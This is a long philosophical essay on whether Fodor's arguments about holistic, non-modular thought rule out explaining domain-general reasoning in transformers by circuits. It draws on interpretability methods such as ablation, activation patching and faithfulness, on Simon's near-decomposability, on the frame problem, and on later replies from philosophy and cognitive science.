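# Whether general reasoning in neural networks is too holistic to be explained by circuits

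## What a circuit is, and what Fodor meant by a module

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that psychologists can explain perception because it relies on modules, specialised mental systems that cannot access most of what a person knows. He also argued that they may never explain general thought, in which any belief can bear on any other. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now try to explain a network's behaviour by finding circuits, small sets of internal parts that together produce that behaviour. The question is whether Fodor's argument shows that this method cannot explain domain-general reasoning, which can draw on and apply to any subject matter.

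### Inside a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

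Each position in the text keeps one vector all the way up the stack, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. For a single layer the bookkeeping is

stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output.

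A layer reads the stream through a linear projection, which picks up only some directions in the vector, and then adds its result back in. This result stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different subspaces (sets of directions) without interfering with each other.

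Attention heads move information between positions. For example, the unfinished sentence "The dogs near the gate" should continue with "are", not "is", but the model makes its prediction at "gate", three words after the plural noun that determines the verb. From the stream at each position, a head computes a query and a key, which determine where it reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies. It compares the query at "gate" with the keys at that position and every earlier one, using a dot product, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "gate". If the query at "gate" matches the keys of subject nouns, and the values carry grammatical number, the head copies the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts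 the verb.

The other half of each layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically about four for every dimension of the stream. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Researchers usually look for a property such as "the subject is plural" as a direction in the stream. The further the vector points that way, the more strongly the network represents the property. They call the property a feature, and they also use that word for the direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) prefer to follow philosophers in calling the direction the vehicle of the representation and the property its content. There is no reason to expect one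 feature per coordinate of the stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons are a more natural place to look, because the nonlinear step acts on each of them separately, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

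### Circuits, and the tests for one

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, or single neurons, or features, with an edge wherever one node's output is part of another's input. A circuit is a small piece of this graph that produces a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, meaning that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how she draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the result.

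The basic test is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see which behaviour is lost. One option is to set the activity to zero, but if it is never normally zero, that alone can disrupt the rest of the network. Mean ablation instead replaces the activity with its average over many inputs.

Activation patching is more targeted and takes three runs. The clean run uses "The dogs near the gate" and the corrupt run uses "The dog near the gate". The third run repeats one of these, but with a single component's activity copied from the other. The component was necessary if copying its corrupt activity into the clean run spoils the answer, and sufficient if copying its clean activity into the corrupt run restores that answer.

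Patching between paired prompts and mean ablation can identify different circuits for the same task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a programming task in which both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching leaves the name unchanged, so it misses the components that copy the name to the end of the prompt, even though the model needs them to do the task. Mean ablation finds these components.

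The scores in this example are invented. Each one is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The dogs near the gate", with different parts of the model left working and the rest ablated.

| What is left working | Preference for "are" |
|---|---|
| The full model | 4.0 |
| The proposed circuit alone | 3.6 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces on its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compute it as

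faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (full model − nothing),

which here is 3.6/4.0, or 90%. The bottom row matters more than it looks. Had the model still preferred "are" by 2.0 with every part ablated, the circuit would have earned only 1.6 of the 2.0 points at stake, and its faithfulness would be 80%.

A high score shows what the circuit can do alone, but not that the model relies on it. In the example, the rest of the network still scores 1.2 without the circuit, or 30% of the full score. Arora and colleagues call this fraction completeness, which is a little confusing because the ideal value is 0. The usual explanation for the remaining score is redundancy, where other components compensate when the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a separate score for how much removing the circuit harms performance.

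The remaining criterion, minimality, requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. Without it, the whole network would count as a perfectly faithful circuit for everything it does. How small a faithful circuit can be varies a great deal with the task. On subject-verb agreement, in a model with eight billion parameters, Arora and colleagues came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. In that study, a circuit of 79 attention heads kept only about 60% of the model's margin for the right label, while one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The paper concedes that, on minimality, its account stops looking like a sparse circuit.

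### Fodor's module

A module's most important feature is encapsulation, which means that it can use only a limited, fixed body of information. In his *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use only that database and current sensory input, which exclude at least some of what the person knows.

Fodor's simplest illustration is a reflex. Even if you are certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, you blink if the friend jabs a finger at your face fast enough. Perception is far more sophisticated than blinking, since it has to infer solid objects from scanty evidence. These inferences need premises beyond the stimulus, but Fodor argued that the premises can come from a small store of information reserved for perception. He thought psychologists had been plainly mistaken in tending to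 conclude that perception must draw on everything a person knows.

Fodor's best evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, and the second looks longer. It still looks longer after the viewer measures both with a ruler. The viewer now believes the lines are equal, but the visual system doesn't use that belief.

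People differ in how strongly they see the illusion, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). Critics have taken this to show that long experience shapes what the visual system does, which may be true during childhood. But encapsulation concerns whether a person's present knowledge can affect what they see now, and the critics grant that the variation doesn't settle that question.

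The other features of modules tend to accompany encapsulation. Each module handles one kind of input, such as colour, faces or the grammar of sentences. Modules run involuntarily, so an English speaker cannot hear English as mere noise. They are fast (people can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker). Their outputs are fairly simple, "dog" rather than "proton", and their intermediate steps are hidden from consciousness. They sit in fixed places in the brain and develop in children on a regular timetable. They also fail in characteristic ways. For example, an injury can take away the ability to recognise faces and little else. Fodor offered these features as a cluster, not a strict definition, and he meant modularity to come in degrees.

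Central systems, Fodor's name for the systems that fix beliefs and make plans, are the opposite of modules in nearly every respect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains that Fodor considered them isotropic, meaning that any piece of information may be relevant to any other, and Quinean, meaning that they depend on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

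### Simon's building

Two decades before Fodor's book, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a general account of why a closed system would be easier to explain. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

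After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. An investigator can therefore study one room at a time and add the slow leak of heat between rooms afterwards.

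Simon's condition is weaker than Fodor's. Encapsulation keeps some information out of a module altogether, whereas Simon's condition allows some to pass between parts, and an explanation by parts still works as long as the amount is small. So a system that isn't modular in Fodor's sense can still be separable enough to explain by its parts.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, but he also noted that complex systems of other kinds might escape our understanding, which would make nearly decomposable ones seem more common than they are. Circuit researchers face the same selection effect, since their well-known examples come only from behaviours in which someone managed to find a circuit.

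The building's rooms are marked by walls, but a neural network has no visible boundaries between its parts. If a table lists the heat flow between every pair of cubicles, the strong links form neat blocks only when cubicles from the same room are listed next to each other. In a shuffled order, the same building seems to have no separate parts. Similarly, a network that looks tangled when described neuron by neuron may still separate cleanly along other directions. Williams and colleagues go further and deny that a network has one correct division into parts, because the best division depends on what the investigator wants to do. They are probably right that several divisions can be useful at once. Still, whether a given division leaves strong or weak links between its parts is a fact about the network, and Simon's condition depends on that fact.

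### Three senses of "holistic"

Calling reasoning holistic may mean that it has *wide access*, that is, any information can affect the outcome. For example, someone deciding when to leave for the airport may have to consider a football match, a burst water main or a child's cough, and could not have listed these in advance.

Calling reasoning holistic may instead mean that it has a *dense mechanism*, in which most of the parts matter on every input. A tent works this way, since all its ropes hold it up at once and loosening any one of them shifts the whole canvas.

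Or the claim may be that there is *no general circuit*, because the few parts that matter on each input differ so much between inputs that no small set explains the ability. Similarly, a handyman needs only two or three tools for any one repair but uses everything in the van over a year.

A process can be holistic in one of these senses and not in another. The tent has a dense mechanism, but little affects it besides its ropes and the weather. A library has wide access, because a reader can request any book, but every request goes through the same catalogue and clerk. An attention head is somewhat like that clerk, in that it uses the same few matrices to retrieve information from any earlier position in the text, whatever the text is about.

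Fodor's premise is about wide access. A circuit explanation would fail if the mechanism were dense or if there were no general circuit, but neither follows from the premise without a further argument.

Experiments can help, but it is easy to conclude wrongly that no general circuit exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small language models, all for one copying task: after "A B C D … A B C", produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, which suggested separate machinery for separate inputs. But repeated searches on the same kind of token also returned different circuits, and when the team ran each circuit on the other circuits' inputs, they found no reliable evidence of specialisation. Edges that turned up only for one kind of token also helped with the others,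 and in every model except the smallest, the core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also trained small transformers that used two different mechanisms for two different rules, and there the same tests did find the difference.

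## Fodor's argument about central thought, 1983 to 2000

In the last part of *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that thought has wide access. He had few experiments to go on, because psychologists in 1983 knew far more about how people see than about how they make up their minds. So he reasoned first from what the modules leave undone, and then from a comparison between ordinary belief and science.

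### From perception to belief

Each module processes only its own kind of input. When a straight stick stands in a glass of water, the visual system represents it as bent, but few adults believe that it is. Some other system must weigh what the person sees against what she remembers and what other people have told her. Fodor calls this process the fixation of belief. The system that carries it out must combine the outputs of vision, hearing and language, so it can't be limited to one kind of input.

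This shows only that central systems are general in their subject matter. They might still be encapsulated, since a system could answer questions on any subject while drawing on very little information.

Fodor turned to science to show that central systems are not like the magistrate. A scientist choosing between hypotheses and a person wondering whether her neighbour has moved out both draw conclusions that the evidence supports but doesn't guarantee. Scientists do this in public over years, and philosophers have written a great deal about how they do it, but nobody can watch a person's private reasoning. Fodor therefore took scientific confirmation as the best available model of how individuals settle their beliefs.

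Scientific confirmation is isotropic, meaning that anything a scientist knows may bear on a hypothesis. Fodor wrote that botany in principle constrains astronomy, if only somebody can think of a way to connect them. In the nineteenth century, for example, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for only some tens of millions of years. Many geologists and biologists thought, correctly, that the rocks and fossils required far more time, so evidence from fossils counted against a theory of the Sun's fuel. Fodor expected such cases because the world is one connected causal system, and scientists don't know in advance how its parts connect. Deciding beforehand which facts could count would therefore assume part of what the inquiry is supposed to find out.

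Confirmation is also Quinean, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that we test hypotheses against the evidence together, not one at a time. Suppose two theories in astrophysics make the same predictions for every test anyone can think of. Scientists may still prefer one because it is simpler, or because it is more conservative, meaning that it requires them to give up fewer of their existing beliefs. That advantage depends on the whole theory and how it fits with everything else they believe, rather than on any single fact.

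An isotropic process might fetch one distant fact and use nothing else, but a Quinean process has to respond to something about all the beliefs together. This more strongly suggests a dense mechanism, though it doesn't require one. For example, a shop's takings for the day depend on every sale, yet the till just adds one number at a time to a running total. It is less clear whether anything like a running total could exist for simplicity, a problem Fodor came back to in 2000.

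The comparison with science is weak because thousands of people do science together, with libraries and over decades, while a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella has neither the libraries nor the time. The information a brain consults may also differ from what a scientist should, in principle, consider. Fodor didn't present the argument as a proof, and in a preview earlier in the book he calls his reason "more or less a priori". Dietrich and Fields object that his thesis commits him to ideal rationality, which they find incompatible with the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

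Still, a modest version of the conclusion is hard to deny. People sometimes settle a question in one part of life with a fact from another, and nobody can list those facts in advance.

### Location and explanation

Fodor also claimed that central systems have no fixed location in the brain and that psychologists may never explain them. Neither claim follows from the claim about access.

Fodor gave a short argument for the claim about the brain. He argued that permanent wiring is useful where the same parts always pass each other the same information, as in the early stages of vision. In a central system, almost any part may need information from almost any other at almost any moment, so he expected the connections there to be diffuse. In the extreme case, he thought, they might as well be random, with no stable match between parts of the brain and parts of reasoning. He also saw support in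 the clinical evidence, because neurologists had found regions where damage takes away speech or the recognition of objects, but no comparable region for thinking in general.

This inference is loose. In a telephone exchange, any subscriber can call any other, yet the exchange has a fixed address and fixed wiring, and an engineer can explain how it works. Earlier in the book, Fodor concedes that the link between kinds of mental mechanism and kinds of neural structure is "a matter less of demonstrative arguments than of elective affinities". He adds that experience may alter connections locally, but that it would be "astonishing" if it produced specialised neural structure on a large scale. He was writing about brains, but the remark also bears on artificial networks, which begin with random weights and get most of their internal organisation from training.

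Only Fodor's claim about explanation would threaten circuit research, and in 1983 he gave little argument for it. He half-jokingly called it "Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science": "the more global … a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it". His example of a very global process was reasoning by analogy, which he thought nobody understood at all.

Fodor's evidence for the law was that psychologists had made "approximately no progress" on thought and the fixation of belief, which he wrote "may well be because of their nonmodularity". But the lack of progress could have other causes. An experimenter can control what reaches a subject's eyes to within a few milliseconds, but can't control or even list what the subject knows. Perception would therefore be easier to study than thought even if both were modular.

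Fodor gives one reason of principle near the end of the book. He writes that a science can succeed only if nature has joints to carve it at, meaning fairly simple subsystems that can be isolated and that behave much the same in isolation as in place. He says that modules meet this condition but isotropic and Quinean systems, by definition, do not.

This is close to Simon's condition of near-decomposability, and it is a reasonable requirement for a system that someone hopes to explain by its parts. But the words "by definition" are a problem, because Fodor had defined isotropic and Quinean processes by the information that can affect a belief, without mentioning parts. A system with a few separable parts could satisfy both definitions if one part could retrieve any information and another tracked the properties of the whole belief system. So in 1983 Fodor had not shown that wide access to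 information makes a system inexplicable, and much of what he later wrote on the subject reads as an attempt to show it.

### The frame problem

One place he looked was artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted computers to reason by formal logic, described a difficulty they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object puts it in a new place.

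An object starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they allow that moving it could change its colour.

The programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another stating that painting it doesn't change its position. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

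The programmer wants a single general rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. This rule requires withdrawing a conclusion whenever there is an exception. For example, we would normally conclude that moving an object leaves its color unchanged, but not if we learn that it was moved into a pot of paint.

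Logicians therefore developed systems in which new information can cancel an old conclusion, but these sometimes gave unexpected results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as little change as possible may conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait, because then the victim does not change from alive to dead. Researchers eventually found ways to handle such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

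In 1983 Fodor raised the larger problem of how a robot's program could determine which of its beliefs to re-evaluate once the robot starts to act. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It must update its belief about where the cup is, but it can keep its belief about the room's temperature. If there was a spoon in the cup, though, the spoon has moved as well.

A robot that knew as much as a person would take far too long if it checked every belief after every movement. Most programs of the time used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates the facts that an action directly changes and leaves the rest unchanged. A robot using this strategy would overlook the spoon unless its task involved spoons.

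Fodor criticized this strategy in his 1987 essay *Modules, Frames, Fridgeons, Sleeping Dogs, and the Music of the Spheres*. The strategy assumes that most things stay the same when something happens, and Fodor invented a property to cast doubt on that assumption. A particle is a "fridgeon" at any time when Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. If being a fridgeon is a genuine property, switching the refrigerator on or off changes a fact about every particle in the universe.

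Programmers can handle fridgeons easily. The robot stores one fact, whether the refrigerator is on, and works out whether something is a fridgeon only if asked. But the sleeping dog strategy works only if the robot's vocabulary includes properties like colour and position and leaves out being a fridgeon. Fodor wanted to know what principle determines which properties to include.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about induction. He defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

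These are real puzzles about justification, but they give little support to the claim that thought can't be explained. Even if no one could say what makes a robot's vocabulary good, an engineer could still explain how the robot uses it.

Deciding what is relevant is harder. Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", because the robot needs some way to tell that it has considered enough. It could consider only what is relevant, but that depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

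The difficulty lies in working out which information is relevant, not simply in accessing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine that takes the words "banana" and "mandolin" and, in a fraction of a second, finds the pages that contain both among several billion. A process can therefore access an enormous store of information quickly. But the person who typed the words, not the search engine, worked out that bananas and mandolins matter to the problem at hand.

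### *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*

Fodor gave his fullest argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The book criticizes the computational theory of mind, which he had defended for decades and still thought the best theory available. According to this theory, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head, and these operations depend only on the symbols' form.

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who believes "if John ran, then Mary swam" and learns that John ran will conclude that Mary swam. A machine can take the same step without understanding either sentence. It checks that "John ran" matches the first half of the longer sentence and copies out the second half. It needs only the shapes of the two sentences, so a physical device can carry out a rational inference.

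This works well for deduction, but much of what central systems do is abduction, or inference to the best explanation, and which explanation is best depends partly on simplicity. Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It complicates your plans badly if you intended to sail to Chicago, but not at all if you intended to drive. The sentence expressing the thought has the same form in both cases, so a machine that responds only to that form can't compute how much the thought complicates your plans.

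Fodor considered a way out, in which the machine examines the sentence and the travel plan together. How much the sentence complicates the plan might then depend on the form of the two combined. This is easy enough for a trip to Chicago. But if the simplicity of a belief can depend on everything the thinker believes, each inference would require examining all her beliefs, and Fodor thought that no brain could do this in the time available. He concluded that it was a mystery how mental processes could be "simultaneously feasible and abductive and mechanical".

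This argument depends on how much computation abduction requires, which Fodor didn't calculate. Going through n beliefs once takes n steps, which may not be slow for a machine that does many steps at the same time. Checking every possible combination of the beliefs takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a billion for 30 beliefs and infeasible for much larger numbers. Whether abduction is feasible depends on which of these it resembles, or on whether some approximation is good enough, and an argument about form alone can't settle that.

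The conclusion is also narrower than the one Fodor drew in 1983. He now had a real argument, but only against explanations in which thinking consists of local operations on the form of symbols. He wrote that a science of the mind's non-modular part "may well have to be different, root and branch". That is bad news for the computational theory, but some other theory could still succeed.

One standard reply is that people don't consider everything. They use heuristics, rules of thumb that rely on a little of the available information and usually give a decent answer. In discussing the frame problem, McDermott had made the related point that people often fail to foresee consequences they could have worked out, as novice chess players do.

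Fodor objected that the thinker first has to choose a heuristic. A person who is unsure whether to invest in potatoes in the current market is usually just as unsure how to decide. She could follow the recent trend in prices, ask a farmer, or look at the weather, and which of these is wise depends on the same open-ended range of facts as the original question. If she needs a second heuristic to choose the first, she will need a third to choose the second, and so on.

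Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, had described a similar regress. In his account, a program can recognise its context only by picking out relevant features, and it can pick those out only by placing them in some broader context.

The objection is strong against anyone who thinks heuristics remove the problem of relevance. It is less convincing as a proof that the regress never ends, because a thinker doesn't have to choose her heuristics by reasoning. Habit or past training may trigger one, and it will sometimes be the wrong one. Fodor would answer that people do too well in unfamiliar situations for this to be a full explanation. The dispute is then about how well such a mechanism performs, which experiments can help answer.

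The book's title is a reply to Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997). Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists held that thought is modular as well, with separate modules for reasoning about physical objects, living things, other people's minds and so on. One proposed module detects cheats in social exchanges. Fodor asked how the right cases would reach this module. Something must first recognise that a situation is a social exchange, and to do that it has to examine other kinds of situation too. So even a mind made of modules seems to need a more general mechanism to decide which module handles each case.

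Researchers still disagree about how a specialised system could use everything a person knows. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose an answer for one case, the ability to understand other people, which they treat as a small programming language called memo. The language has built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", and the mind writes a short program in it to reason about a particular situation. Memo contains no facts about mazes or the rules of noughts and crosses, so each program brings in such knowledge as needed.

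The language can therefore stay fixed and specialised while the programs written in it draw on any subject. Fodor's difficulty remains, but it now arises when the mind decides what to put into the program.

Fodor didn't think that neural networks solved the problem, though many psychologists already preferred them to sentence-like symbols. In a system of symbols, the thinker can copy "there will be no wind tomorrow" from one plan into another, and it remains the same sentence. Fodor thought a node in a network was different, because its identity depends on its connections to the other nodes. On his view, a node whose connections change is no longer the same node, and a similar node in a second network isn't the same node either. But his account of simplicity requires the same belief to have different effects in different surroundings. He concluded that networks can't even represent the situation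 that needs explaining.

The objection assumes that a belief corresponds to a node and that only a change of connections can change the node's effects. The second assumption can fail even in a very simple network. Suppose that one node is active when the forecast is for no wind, another when the plan is to sail, and a third only when both of the others are active. The forecast then disrupts the sailing plan but not the driving plan, even though no connections have changed.

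Transformers don't fit the first assumption either, because their features are usually directions rather than nodes, and the same direction can appear at any position in any text. The attention heads also compute which positions to read from anew for each input. So a transformer can carry the same information into different contexts and use it differently in each, which Fodor thought a network could not do. His question about relevance remains, but in a transformer it becomes the question of how queries and keys come to match.

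## Replies from philosophy and brain science, 1988 to 2013

Fodor's argument depends on people being very good at finding what is relevant to a question. If they only do it roughly, their brains may not need to do anything mysterious. Several of his critics began with this objection.

### Everyday thought and science

Fodor used science as his model for thought, and Pinker objected to the comparison in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). He argued that science has far more time and people than an individual does, and that histories of science leave out most of the failures, such as phlogiston and cold fusion, whereas psychologists watch ordinary people make mistakes as they happen. He doubted that a typical person, alone and unprompted, would ever work out that metals need not be solid.

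Fodor anticipated the objection, and his whole answer in 2000 was that the structure of human thought can't plausibly have changed a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, since the objection contrasts a single mind with an institution, not old minds with new ones. Fodor's answer is better than it looks, though, because somebody still had to think of the idea that fossils bear on the age of the Sun, so single minds do sometimes make distant connections. But Fodor's argument requires that they do so reliably, which the example doesn't show.

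Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, argue that Fodor conflated several claims about holism because he didn't separate different types of theory about scientific inference. For instance, a theory of when evidence supports a hypothesis need not describe how scientists think.

The word "reliable" also matters to the dispute over heuristics. Fodor had argued that someone unsure whether to invest in potatoes would be just as unsure which rule of thumb to trust. Pinker replies that real investors follow the crowd, a brother-in-law or a confident stranger on the telephone, and often lose money. If people choose their heuristics badly, a theory of reasoning doesn't have to explain how they pick good ones.

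Richard Samuels argued that a system can be fast without encapsulation as long as it draws on only a little information each time, even if that information varies between occasions. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the little information people draw on is so often useful.

Samuels also attributed psychology's slow progress on thought to the difficulty of testing it. Sprevak (2010) reports in *Computation and cognitive science* that Samuels added that rival theories handle holism no better than the computational theory does. That point applies equally to neural networks, and in 2010 it was hard to dispute.

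### Global properties from local steps

Pinker offered a mechanism, the constraint satisfaction network. Each node stands for a proposition. Connections are positive between propositions that support each other and negative between those that conflict. The nodes adjust to one another until the network settles.

Suppose that a node has the value +1 if the network accepts the proposition and −1 if it rejects it. The coherence of the whole set is then

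coherence = sum over all pairs of (connection × first value × second value).

Coherence is a global property of the kind that worried Fodor, but no part of the network calculates it or needs to. For example, the node "my neighbour is away" might have a connection of +2 to "her post is piling up" and −1 to "her lights come on at night", both of which the network accepts. The node's input is then 2 − 1 = +1. If the node was at −1, it switches to +1, and the network's coherence rises by 2, twice the size of the input. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that such a step never lowers the total if connections are symmetric and nodes change one at a time.

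The network can settle on a set of beliefs that no single change would improve, even though a larger rearrangement would. Something must also set the connections between nodes. In a densely connected network, a node's final value may depend on nearly every other node, so the dense connections that make global thought feasible would also make a circuit explanation fail.

The links between propositions can be sparse, however. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to update probabilities when each proposition bears directly on only a few others. If 30 propositions form a tree, with 29 links and no loops, sending one message in each direction along every link gives the exact answer. This takes 58 messages, while going through every combination of true and false would mean checking more than a billion. Any proposition can still affect any other through the links between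 them. With many loops, exact updating can become infeasible again, so whether a person could update their beliefs this way depends largely on how interconnected those beliefs are.

### Massive modularity

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, Dan Sperber, and Peter Carruthers gave a bolder reply, denying that there is a central system at all. They argued that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules, a view known as massive modularity.

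Cosmides's best-known evidence came from a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to see whether someone has broken a rule. Fewer than a quarter usually choose correctly when the rule is abstract, but about three-quarters do when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without earning it. She and Tooby inferred that the mind has a module for detecting cheats. Sperber believed in massive modularity but disagreed about this case. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed that people also do well on rules that don't involve cheating, if the wording makes the right cards seem relevant.

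In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers shares Fodor's worry that no processor could search all of a person's beliefs in time, and concludes that modules must do the thinking. To make this plausible, he drops most of the features Fodor attributed to modules and keeps a weakened form of encapsulation, in which a module can take a proposition on any subject as input, provided that it searches only a small store of information while processing it.

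He then needs a way to combine the modules' outputs, and he proposes language. One module may produce "the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "the toy is by the blue wall". The language system merges them into a sentence about a long blue wall, since grammar allows a second adjective. The person hears this sentence in inner speech, and the modules process it as new input.

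Fodor had objected that something more general than the modules must route each case to the right one. Clark Barrett answered in 2005 by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme shares a solution with thousands of kinds of molecule but acts only on those that fit it, so nothing has to sort the molecules beforehand. Modules could likewise all have access to the same pool of representations. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars made a related proposal that year, in which specialised processes compete to broadcast information to all the others.

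Barrett's answer removes the need for a router, but it doesn't explain how a situation comes to have a recognisable "shape". Seeing that a dinner invitation is really a bribe, for example, may take a good deal of thought. The dispute over modules has not ended. In 2022 David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz urged evolutionary psychologists to abandon the word, because the two sides had been talking about different levels of explanation.

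The proposal shows how a system as a whole can draw on a wide range of information even when each part uses very little of it, whether or not the mind is built this way.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on networks

Fodor's most influential argument against neural networks was about systematicity, not relevance. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), he and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, like words in a sentence. But a neural network need not have it, because one could wire a network to represent the first thought and not the second.

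They allowed that a network might implement a system of symbols, much as transistors implement a computer program. But they argued that the symbols would then provide the explanation, and that the network would interest mainly neurologists.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without containing anything like a sentence. In his scheme John, Mary and the roles of lover and loved are all vectors, and the thought is

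John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other to make a grid. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the grid by "lover" gives back John exactly. Swapping John and Mary gives a different grid made from the same ingredients.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the grid doesn't really contain "John". They argued that the grid is one pattern of activity and "John" is only something that can be extracted from it mathematically, so "John" can't cause anything. This objection is weak by the standards of circuit research. An experimenter can subtract John ⊗ lover from the grid, put Mary ⊗ lover in its place, and see whether the network's answer changes. If it does, John ⊗ lover has a causal role.

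The argument over systematicity continues. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on thousands of miniature languages, in which invented words stood for colours or for operations such as repeating a colour. They reported that it generalised to new combinations about as systematically as people do. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, reran the model and questioned this result. They found that 179 of 200 validation languages repeated combinations of operations from training, differing only in the particular words and colours. On its worst language, the model got only 41% of the answers right and confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

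These were the model's worst cases, and results from a small network trained on colour sequences are weak evidence about large language models. Even a perfect score would not show how the network reached its answers. But if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that systematic thought requires rearrangeable parts, then a network that thinks systematically must contain such parts, and researchers can look for them.

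### Horgan and Tienson: thoughts without rules

In *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), Terence Horgan and John Tienson agreed with Fodor that central thought is isotropic and Quinean, and even that thoughts have a sentence-like structure, but they drew the opposite lesson. They rejected the assumption that thinking follows rules a programmer could state in terms of the thoughts themselves.

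Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. What a person concludes can depend on anything she believes, and on how her beliefs fit together.
2. No tractable algorithm that works on representations of those beliefs could take all of this into account.
3. People nevertheless reach sensible conclusions quickly.
4. So something other than such an algorithm takes them from one thought to the next.

Fodor got about this far and declared a mystery. Horgan and Tienson thought that networks offered a way out.

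At any moment, a network's activity is a point in a space with one dimension for each node. The connections determine which point the activity moves to next, as the slope of a hillside determines where a ball rolls. Some points realise thoughts. Learning changes the connections until the activity tends to move from the point for one set of thoughts to the point for a sensible next set.

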